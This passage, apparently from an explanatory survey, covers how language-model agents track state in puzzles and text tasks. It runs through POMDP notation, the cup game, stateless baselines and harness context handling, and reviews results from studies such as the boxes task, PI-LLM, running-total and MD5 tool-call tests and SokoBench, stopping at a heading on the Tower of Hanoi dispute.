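# State tracking by language-model agents in long interactive puzzles

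## States, observations and static questions

State tracking is the ability to keep an up-to-date account of a situation as events change it. A chess player needs it to follow a game by listening to the moves. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, needs it when working as an agent, which means that software gives the model a task, carries out each action it chooses, reports the result and prompts it for the next one. In a puzzle such as a Rubik's cube, every turn of a face produces a new position, and an agent that keeps reasoning from the old one will choose moves that no longer have the intended effect.

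*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) divides state tracking into three components: a representation of the system, an understanding of how each action changes it, and a memory of its current state. To solve a puzzle, an agent must also read the board correctly (perception) and choose moves that lead towards a solution (planning). A failed attempt can look much the same whether state tracking, perception or planning went wrong.

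A small game can introduce the terms. Five identical cups stand in a row, at places numbered 1 to 5, and someone puts a ball under one of them in full view. At each step, a random draw picks two places and the cups there swap, along with the ball if it is under one of them. Suppose the ball starts at place 2 and the draws are 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 4. The ball goes to 5, stays there, moves to 4 and ends at 1. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025), a set of tests for models that read images as well as text, uses a three-cup version of this game.

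### The notation of a decision process

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the usual notation, using the example of a robot that cannot be sure where it is in a building. Its model, a partially observable Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a set of observations, an observation function, and a reward that defines the goal.

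The state, s, is everything about the puzzle at a given moment that determines what each possible action will do. In the cup game, the state is a single number, the ball's place. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes mazes where a treasure chest opens only for an agent that has the key, so their state has to include both where the agent is and whether it holds the key.

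The transition function T describes how actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a, taken in state s, ends in state s′. Their robot sometimes overshoots a corridor, so its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A cup swap always works, so if the ball is at 5 and the action swaps 4 and 5, the new state is 4 with probability 1. T works the same way whether the action is picked at random, as in the cup game, or by the agent, as in most puzzles. Applying T once for each action gives the final state, which Cohen and Mooney write as a function of the starting state and the whole sequence of actions.

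Some actions change only what the agent can see. In *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of Rubik's cube tests, the agent can either turn a face of the cube, which is a state-altering action, or look at the cube from another side, which leaves every sticker where it was. Peeking under a cup and putting it back would likewise leave the ball in place. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish the two kinds of action, reasoning that in general every action both changes the world and yields information. The distinction is useful for puzzles because only a state-altering action makes an earlier description of the puzzle out of date.

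An observation, o, is what the agent receives after an action. It may show the whole state or only part of it. A picture of one face of a Rubik's cube shows 9 of the cube's 54 stickers. The other 45 belong to the hidden state, which the agent has to work out from the history. In the cup game, the row of cups looks the same after every swap, so the ball's place is hidden from the first swap onwards. The agent can still know exactly where the ball is if it knows the starting place and has seen every swap. An agent that responded only to the latest picture would do the same thing wherever the ball was.

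What the agent takes the state to be is its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues define a belief b as a probability for each possible state, and give the rule for updating it after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o), the probability of seeing o if the new state is s′, gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent knows that the ball is at place 2, then learns that two places were swapped but not which two. Of the ten possible pairs, six leave out place 2 and four include it, one for each other place. The belief becomes 0.6 for place 2 and 0.1 for each of the rest. If the agent now peeks at place 2 and finds nothing, the probability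 of place 2 drops to zero and those of the other four places rise to 0.25 each.

Researchers who study language models use the word "belief" more loosely. A model rarely gives a full set of probabilities, so they take its belief to be whatever its answers, notes or actions imply, which is often one definite guess.

Kaelbling and colleagues also divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action. This division clearly separates tracking from planning. A language model does both with the same network, often in the same paragraph of reasoning, so an experimenter has to separate them by choosing what to ask the model and what information to give it.

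### Where the state can be

An agent can get the current state from the visible board, from the text in its context, or from the model's activations.

In a shell game with glass cups, the agent could see the ball after every swap and answer from the latest observation alone. Many puzzles likewise show their full state after every move, so the agent does not need to remember earlier moves. It still needs to update the state itself, because to plan three moves ahead it must work out positions the board has not yet shown.

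The context is all the text and images that the model receives when it produces its next output. It can hold the state implicitly, as a list of the ball's starting place and every swap, which the model has to work through to get the answer, or explicitly, as a note such as "the ball is now at 4". Models that reason in writing before they answer often produce such notes as they go, and Potapov has one version of an agent write notes about its progress before each move, as a working memory. Notes are easy to use, but a model can easily write a wrong one, and if it relies on that note it will carry the mistake forward.

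A model that answers the cup question with a single word, writing nothing down first, must work out where the ball is using only its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes its input. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* that the transformer, the usual design of language model, is badly suited to this. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so the model has to compute them in order, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to do it. A long enough sequence of swaps needs more layers than the model has. Writing down the ball's place after each swap avoids this limit, because the model then only has to work out one swap at a time.

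Alternatively, the activations may never hold a running account. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) considers this possibility for stories about objects moving between boxes. A model might update its picture of every box as it reads, in which case its activations at the end of the story should encode the contents of all of them. Or it might wait until a question names one box, and work out the contents of that box alone. Because both methods can give correct answers, researchers tell them apart with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information, such as the contents of a box, from the activations.

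### What the model keeps between calls

A standard language model has access to earlier calls only through what the harness returns to it. The harness is the software that supplies observations to the model, executes its actions and controls what stays in the context. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the model alone as having no memory between calls and no loop, and notes that people in the field commonly define an agent as a model plus a harness.

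*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model asks for an action, such as running a command. The harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the existing text, and sends all of the text back to the model as a new input. The model's weights do not change during this process. Forty moves into a puzzle, the model is therefore reading a transcript of those moves, and it can use what it worked out at move twelve only if the transcript contains it or allows the model to work it out again.

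Model providers document the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, and developers send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI's documentation calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but the model still has to receive it as input. Servers may also reuse computation from an earlier call, which Bolin describes as a way to save work. Reuse requires the new input to begin exactly as the old one did, so it gives the model no information that the input lacks.

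The harness's design therefore affects tracking. For example, a model writes reasoning before it acts, and harnesses differ in how much of that reasoning they send back on later turns. The part that stays available is called retained reasoning. If the agent concluded at the third swap that the ball was at 4, and the harness drops that reasoning, the agent must start again from the list of swaps. This takes extra work but loses no information, as long as the list is complete.

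A long puzzle can exceed the limit on how much a model can process in one call. The harness may then cut the oldest messages. In the cup game, this would remove the ball's starting place, and the remaining swaps wouldn't be enough to find the ball. Or the harness may use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. A one-line summary of the ball's current place would be enough to keep tracking it, but if the summary were wrong, the agent would no longer have the swaps to check it against.

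### Three tasks and a stateless baseline

With the same cups, an experimenter can ask the agent to say where the ball started, to say where it is after k swaps, or to try to reveal it by lifting a cup.

A static question asks about a state that the agent receives in full and that no action changes before the answer, such as where the ball started. Rezaee and colleagues call the number of updates before a question its depth, so a static question has depth 0. Static questions test whether the agent can read the description and answer in the required form, which a model can do perfectly without being able to track state.

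Working out where the ball is after k swaps does require tracking. The task's horizon is the number of dependent steps, here k. Researchers also use "horizon" for the number of steps an agent can complete at a stated success rate. A correct answer is still weaker evidence of tracking than it appears. If the last swap in the run above had been 2 and 4, the ball would have ended at place 2, where it began, and an agent that ignored all four swaps would have answered correctly.

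Rezaee and colleagues use a control of this kind, the stateless baseline, which disregards every update and answers from the initial state. For the cup game its expected score follows from two facts. If the ball is at its starting place, the next swap leaves it there with probability 0.6. If it is somewhere else, exactly one of the ten possible swaps brings it back, so it returns with probability 0.1. Writing p(k) for the probability that the ball is at its starting place after k swaps:

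p(k+1) = 0.6 p(k) + 0.1 (1 − p(k)) = 0.1 + 0.5 p(k)

With p(0) = 1, the solution is

p(k) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ

The baseline is right 60% of the time after one swap, 40% after two, 30% after three and 25% after four. It gets close to the 20% expected from blind guessing only after more than four swaps.

A raw score can therefore overstate tracking, especially when there are few swaps. Suppose an agent follows every swap in some games and answers with the starting place in the rest. A score of 70% would mean that it followed the ball in only 25% of games if there was one swap, and in 60% if there were four. Real agents fail in messier ways, so this correction is a rough guide.

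Adding objects to a test can make it easier for a model that ignores the updates. With n cups, the baseline scores 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 2/(n − 1))ᵏ after k swaps. For three cups, the second term vanishes after a single swap and the baseline falls to one in three, the same as guessing. For ten cups, it is still right 43% of the time after four swaps, because most swaps do not involve the ball's cup.

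One remedy is to ask only about things that have changed, as Rezaee and colleagues do in one of their control experiments. The stateless baseline then scores zero. In the cup game, an agent that noticed how the questions were chosen could still rule out the starting place and guess among the other four, so the score to beat would be 25%. Published baselines vary considerably between tasks for reasons like these.

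Lifting a cup also requires the agent to turn its belief into a command. The game then records what the command did, regardless of what the agent said about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Why an agent lifts the wrong cup

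The table lists six possible causes of an agent lifting the wrong cup and, for each, a way to design a test that holds it fixed.

| Cause | In the cup game | How a test can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the board | The agent sees cups 1 and 3 trade places when the swap was 1 and 4 | Give the positions and moves as text |
| Not knowing the rule | It assumes the ball stays put while the cups move over it | State the rule and check it on one swap |
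| Updating wrongly | It has the ball at 5, reads that 4 and 5 swapped, and still has it at 5 | Show the full state after every action |
| Losing the history | The starting place has dropped out of the context | Put the whole game into one input |
| Planning badly | It may peek once before lifting, and peeks at a place it has already ruled out | Ask about the state instead of asking for a move, or supply a program that finds the moves |
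| Executing badly | It means cup 4 and sends the command for cup 3 | Score the stated answer, or check the command against the stated intention |

No single design controls for all six and still tests an agent at work. For example, a text version of the game can list every swap in one input and ask where the ball is. This removes the picture, the risk of a lost history, and nearly all of the planning and execution, so a wrong answer probably comes from the rule or the updating. A one-swap question can help to separate those two. But the result is weak evidence of how the same model would do over forty turns with a harness that trims its context. A long interactive puzzle tests that, but it doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Length makes the cause harder to find, because small error rates compound and one early mistake can spoil every later move.

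Comparing two versions of a test further narrows down why a model fails. In both of Cohen and Mooney's versions of the shell game, the starting position and the final answer are in text, and only the swaps change, from words to pictures. Any gap between the two scores must come from the pictures, but it does not show whether the model misread them or read them correctly and failed to apply the swaps. Finding out requires a separate check, such as asking the model to name the swap in a single picture.

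Asking an agent about its beliefs in the middle of a puzzle may improve its tracking, because the answer stays in the context, where the agent can consult it later, unless the harness removes it. For example, an agent that must say where the ball is after every swap produces notes that it might not have made otherwise. Researchers can avoid this effect by asking a copy of the run and letting the original continue without the question.

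The harness affects every row of the table because it controls how the board appears, how much history is kept and which commands are valid. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. The same model might find the ball when the harness keeps every swap but miss it when the harness keeps only the last ten messages, so a state-tracking score applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

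## Text tests of initial and updated states

In the simplest test of state tracking, researchers give a model a written description of a situation and a list of changes to it, then ask about the final state. The hard part is writing questions that the model cannot answer correctly if it ignores the changes.

### The boxes task

In 2021, researchers gave language models descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. They trained a probe to read the contents of each beaker from the models' activations. The probe was right about three-quarters of the time, which looked like evidence of state tracking. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed the same data. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state when the probe was tested. Many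 others were empty, often because of an instruction to drain them, which makes their earlier contents irrelevant. Only 12.4% were neither in their initial state nor empty. The probe was right on 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the rest.

Kim and Schuster then built a test without these shortcuts. It starts with seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. For example, the book might start in Box 1 and the key in Box 2. One operation moves the key from Box 2 to Box 1, and the next removes the book from Box 1. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains", and its answer counts only if it names everything in the box (here, the key) and nothing else. There is no operation for emptying a whole box, so the model cannot safely ignore what came earlier.

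They reported results separately for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents matched the initial description. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, did well on the unchanged boxes and badly on the changed ones because it mostly repeated the initial description. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a control that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven operations on the same box, it still gave the full contents in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of computer code, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) later found, in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, that extra training on code improves open models' performance on the task.

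The boxes task still allows one shortcut. No two objects share a name, so a model can always answer correctly by reading "remove the hat from Box 0" as "there is no longer a hat anywhere". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* adds three kinds of case in which this shortcut fails, with 300 examples of each. In one, the hat is in Box 3, an instruction removes a hat from Box 0, which has none, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. In another, the text takes an object out of one box and later puts it into a different one. CodeLlama-13B left out the object in 62% of these cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%.

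### Accuracy by number of updates

Rezaee and colleagues varied the number of updates from 0 to 10 in three small tasks. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap places in pairs, and the question is whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, one person starts with an apple, one with a banana and one with nothing, and they swap what they are holding. In Lights, five switches control the lights in three rooms, and the text lists which switches someone pressed.

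At depth 0, almost every model was close to perfect. The clearest exception was Llama 3 8B, which scored 46% on LinearWorld's left-or-right question, no better than guessing. Every model scored at least 96% on the other two tasks, so the later errors on those tasks came from the updates.

The table gives part of the HandSwap results. "With reasoning" means the model was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

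| HandSwap accuracy | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Stateless baseline | 100% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 34% |

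The stateless baseline drops to about one in three after a single swap, as it does in the game with three cups. GPT-3.5 scored well above it at depth 1, so it followed the first swap in many cases. From the third swap onwards, it scored about the same as the baseline. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that even the models that fail at greater depths follow the state to some extent, but on HandSwap this is true only of the first swap or two.

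Instructing Llama 3 70B to write out its reasoning raised its score at depth 5 from 32% to 82%. GPT-4o had almost nothing to gain from the instruction, partly because it wrote out its reasoning anyway. Its answers grew longer with depth almost as consistently without the instruction (correlation 0.85) as with it (0.91), so its score without the instruction is poor evidence that it can track swaps without writing anything down.

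The number of updates is only a rough measure of difficulty. At depth 5, Llama 3 70B without reasoning scored 88% on Lights and 32% on HandSwap. A likely reason is that a switch in Lights turns a light on or off regardless of its previous state, so the model only has to find the last press that affects the room, whereas a swap acts on the result of all the swaps before it. Similarly, when Rezaee and colleagues replaced the swaps in LinearWorld with moves of a stated distance, the models did better, often by adding up one person's moves separately, which works in any order. The turns of a Rubik's cube are more like swaps, since making the same two turns in a different order usually gives a different result.

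The study dates from November 2025, but the newest models it tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3, came out in 2024. GPT-4o made almost no errors at ten updates, so the tasks leave little room to measure improvement in later models.

Longer histories still cause errors in newer models. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (November 2026), Guo and Guo had models read a log of events that grant, withdraw and restore permissions, then say whether a service may act now. The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, so the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that overlooks the difference gives the same answer to both and scores 50%. Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256. The strongest model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 95% after 256 events and 87% after 1,024. It scored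 99% when it read the current state instead of the 1,024-event log, so its errors on the log came mainly from working out that state.

They also tested reading an event separately from applying it. Shown one line at a time, Qwen2.5-14B interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly. When the model applied these interpreted updates to a table itself, accuracy after 256 events was below 60%, compared with 80% when an ordinary program applied them. They tested only open models, which trail the best commercial systems, so it is still unknown how long a log the leading models of late 2026 could follow.

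### Questions after every step

An experiment first published in *Can You Follow Me?* (Yang and Ettinger, October 2023) asks a model for the full state after every step. A single question at the end would not show when the model went wrong. The experiment tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could take in about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (August 2026), also describes it.

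The setting has ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opens one box and takes one key, and the model then lists 20 values: whether each box is open and whether the agent has each key. With two worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual values right but only 22% of the complete lists. Most of this gap is expected, because a model that gets each of 20 values right 92% of the time, independently, gets the whole list right 19% of the time. The 92% is also only slightly better than the 90% that copying a correct list from the previous step would score, since each step changes only two values.

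Accuracy fell in later steps, possibly because the states were more complicated, with some boxes open and some closed, rather than because ChatGPT had more updates to follow. As a control, the experimenters skipped some early steps and started ChatGPT in the state those steps would have produced. The share of complete lists it got right rose from 22% to 46% with two worked examples, and from 36% to 60% with five. ChatGPT therefore handled complicated states better when it did not have to work them out. The effect was less consistent when random strings of letters replaced words like "opened". The score then rose from 19% to 48% with two examples but only from 52% to 54% with five, a difference too small to mean much with 50 samples in each condition.

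Yang sorts the answers by comparing each value with the model's answer one step earlier. Suppose the first step opens Box 4 and no later step touches it, so the correct entry is "open" throughout. The table shows how a model could make all three kinds of mistake on this box.

| Step | What happens | Model's entry for Box 4 | Yang's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box 4 opens | Open | Correct update |
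| 2 | Box 2 opens | Closed | Hallucinated update: the entry changes though nothing changed the box |
| 3 | Box 5 opens | Closed | Dirty read: the earlier error stays |
| 4 | Box 1 opens | Open | Accidentally correct: the entry changes back for no reason |

Errors grew mainly among values that the current step should not have changed. ChatGPT increasingly changed correct values for no reason and repeated values that it already had wrong. It also corrected wrong values by accident more often, particularly when the instructions reversed the usual meanings, so that "True" meant that a box had not been opened. A score at the last step counts these corrections as successes. The categories overlap a little in practice because each value is either true or false. As Yang points out, an error that seems to persist from one step to the next may sometimes be a new error that matches the old one.

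### Overwriting the same values

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduces PI-LLM, a test named after proactive interference, the psychologists' term for older memories getting in the way of newer ones. The model reads a stream of updates to as many as 46 keys, such as "landform" or "tools", and then gives the latest value of each. If "landform" goes from moraine to plain to valley to dune, the answer is dune. The model doesn't have to calculate anything, because each value replaces the one before.

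With 46 keys, each doubling of the number of updates per key lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. By 400 updates, most models were at or approaching zero, though the largest stayed more accurate. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were usually values the key had held shortly before its last one. As updates increased, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually many were values that had never appeared.

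More updates also make the input longer, which could itself hurt accuracy. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46, a drop that input length alone can't explain. However, changing the number of keys to report doesn't change how many outdated values compete with each correct one.

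Guo and Guo varied the number of updates to the key in question in their permission logs. Raising it from 3 to 17 made almost no difference to two Qwen models' performance, while adding events about other keys and lengthening the log each clearly hurt performance. Repeated overwriting may still matter in more extreme cases, since 17 updates is far fewer than 400.

In PI-LLM, telling the model to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange, which consisted of a question about the current values, an invented answer and the start of a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. This method only works if the model doesn't need anything from before the inserted exchange.

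Models that reason before answering did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons. Reasoning did help in HandSwap, probably because it breaks a calculation there into small steps, while here a model would have to copy out thousands of updates to get the same benefit. Some reasoning models reached their output limit at around 100 updates. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they do not cover models released since.

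### People and small models on short stories

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) tested 48 people and several language models on short stories, which resemble ordinary reading more than the boxes task or PI-LLM does. In one story, Lila tidies her room, puts a bookmark into a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The question is where the bookmark is. Harder stories have more objects and places.

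People answered about 75% of the open questions and 79% of the two-option questions correctly. Their accuracy on the open questions fell from 87% on the easiest stories to 65% on the hardest they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level. To test smaller models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations of the story, one consistent with the object's true location and one not. By this measure, a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family matched people. Earlier work with the boxes task had found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code.

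Drożdż and Heilbron think that the boxes task understates models' ability because it is closer to running a program than to understanding a story. Most people would need a pen and paper to follow a dozen operations on seven numbered boxes. They also argue that having to produce an answer can hide a small model's ability. In the OLMo 2 family, extra training to follow instructions raised scores on open questions by as much as 52 points but did not raise scores based on comparing probabilities. The models did not seem to rely on familiar associations, since replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than 3 points.

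The stories are also easier because, in the published examples, the object in the question moves at most once after the story first gives its location, even at the hardest level. The answer is always the object's last stated location, as with the last relevant press in Lights. A small model could do well on these stories and still lose track of a box after seven operations on it.

The comparison with people is also limited. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, partly to stop them from treating it as a puzzle or taking notes, while the models had the whole text in their context when they answered. The result shows that models can outperform hurried readers, but people who had more time and could take notes would probably make far fewer mistakes.

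### Events the model did not choose

In all of these tests, the experimenter chooses the events and the model only reports the result. An agent solving a puzzle also has to choose between moves and decide, without being told, which part of the state matters. In the boxes task, the question names the box, and there is evidence from activations that models gather the relevant facts only when it does.

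Mistakes also have different consequences. A model that loses track partway through a written list of swaps doesn't affect the swaps that follow, but an agent that loses track of a puzzle chooses its next move based on a false belief, and that move changes the puzzle. The agent usually sees part of the board after each move, though, so it has a chance to notice its mistake. A fixed text gives the model no such chance, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would notice a mistake in a puzzle.

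## Carrying out a long procedure whose rules are known

Researchers can rule out bad planning as the cause of a failure by writing the plan into the prompt or choosing a task where the next step is always obvious. The model then only has to apply a known rule to the current state many times in a row.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of each other, and one error ruins the result. The chance that it completes n steps is

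P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon, the number of steps the model completes in half of its attempts:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from about 69 steps to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress, since the same improvement is only 0.9 percentage points on a one-step test.

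Real agents can violate each of these assumptions. An agent that repairs some of its mistakes will last longer than the formula predicts. For example, an agent with 99% accuracy that fixes nine in ten of its errors will get about as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that fixes none.

Some steps may also be harder than others. *LEAD* (2026) reports that when the prompt included the solution strategy, models' errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. For the same average accuracy, uneven difficulty makes success less likely. A model that averages 99.9% accuracy over 1,000 steps finishes 37% of the time if every step is equally hard. If it is perfect on 998 steps and has an even chance of failing each of the other two, it finishes only 25% of the time.

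Clustering errors in particular runs has the opposite effect. If half of the runs are flawless and the other half have a 2% error rate, average accuracy is still 99%, but 62% of runs get through 69 steps without an error, instead of 50%.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a dictionary of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and gives the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "brain", worth −45, the answer is 12. Because the model is given each word to look up and has the dictionary in its context, it doesn't need to plan or remember any facts.

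They first tested models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn, even in runs with no earlier mistakes. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not appear to level off.

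Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately to find out which part was hard. Models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two given numbers. They did less well when adding each new number to their own previous total, and their accuracy slowly fell over time. The full task, which combines the running total with the lookup, was harder still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is managing the state. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) supports this with a test in which the model writes down a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting extra text into the context impaired the model's counting far more than its handling of the current item.

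Looking up a rule is not always easy, however. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tests models by having them execute a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. Models often failed because they picked the wrong rule when each state had many, rather than because there were many states to track. Larger models did better on short runs but were still unreliable on long ones.

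### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. They replaced its earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of a longer context. The largest models tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But all the models did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

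Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first mistake, since there is no earlier one to copy. It therefore makes no difference when a single mistake ruins the result, but it matters in an interactive puzzle, where the agent carries on after a mistake and may recover. Sinha and colleagues estimate from notes on failed runs in three tests of agents that 20% to 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because they judged the runs by hand and because an agent can also repeat a mistake for lack of a better idea.

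Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. When these models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results and used up the context faster. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns in this task.

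Written reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

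Because the order of the additions doesn't affect the total, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with two-by-two matrix multiplication, where order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and all improved substantially with it.

### Computing a digest through 196 tool calls

A running total is a single number, and a model that gets it wrong can still continue the task. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a less forgiving test, in which gpt-oss-120b has to compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a fixed-length code called a digest.

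MD5's state consists of four numbers, a, b, c and d, each up to about 4.3 billion. Each of the 64 rounds combines them into one new number, which becomes b, while the old b becomes c, the old c becomes d and the old d becomes a. The model makes three tool calls per round, plus two at the start and two at the end, for a total of 196.

The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to copy the right numbers into each call and shift the roles correctly between rounds. If it sends a wrong number, the tool returns the correct result for that number, so the model gets no sign of the error. A single wrong number scrambles the whole digest, and Pai and Xian avoided well-known inputs whose digests the model might have memorised, so a correct digest is strong evidence that the model carried the state accurately throughout.

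On servers from the hosting company Fireworks, the model produced a digest in 34 of 105 runs, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. In some of the other 71 runs, the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, and others were development runs that the experimenters aborted. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, which is too low if many were aborted. On servers from another company, Groq, only 2 of 73 runs produced a digest, and both were wrong. Success also depended on the harness keeping the model's reasoning in its context between calls.

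Under the pⁿ formula, finishing 196 steps 62% of the time requires an accuracy of about 99.75% per step. But the errors were not spread evenly. The most common new error was shifting the four numbers incorrectly. In seven long runs, and in no successful run, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping the second half of one of MD5's 16-round blocks.

Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with other copies of gpt-oss-120b, using the majority of three answers for each operation. These copies rarely got the arithmetic wrong. When a run failed, it was nearly always because the main model had carried a number forward incorrectly, and correcting all the arithmetic did not rescue such runs. As with the running total, the model could do the individual operations but had trouble carrying their results forward.

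### Counting along a corridor

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. Every correct move is in the same direction, so the model only needs to work out how many moves to make. It receives the map as text and must give the exact list of moves in one answer.

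DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b were tested on corridors of length 5 to 100, with 32 attempts per length. All three did well on short corridors, but accuracy fell sharply beyond 25 to 30 moves and was close to zero on the longest. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

Monti and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to counting drift, a small chance of losing count at each square, which compounds as in the pⁿ formula. That formula predicts a steady decline, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose again at around length 50. They suspect that memorisation caused the rise but could not check this.

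In another test, GPT-5-mini wrote a formal description of the puzzle and a planning program worked out the moves. Accuracy still declined, but more slowly than without the program. Since the program follows the rules exactly, the remaining errors must have come from the descriptions. Only 7 of 320 attempts failed because of incorrect syntax. In many others, the syntax was valid but the description led to the wrong number of moves. Vertical corridors caused more trouble than horizontal ones.

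This suggests that GPT-5-mini often misread the length of the corridor before making any moves. If so, SokoBench is weaker evidence about state tracking than it first appears. Without the planning program, a model could fail by misreading the map or by losing count while writing its answer, and the scores don't show which happened. Asking the model for the length of the corridor, a static question, would help to tell these errors apart.

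### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

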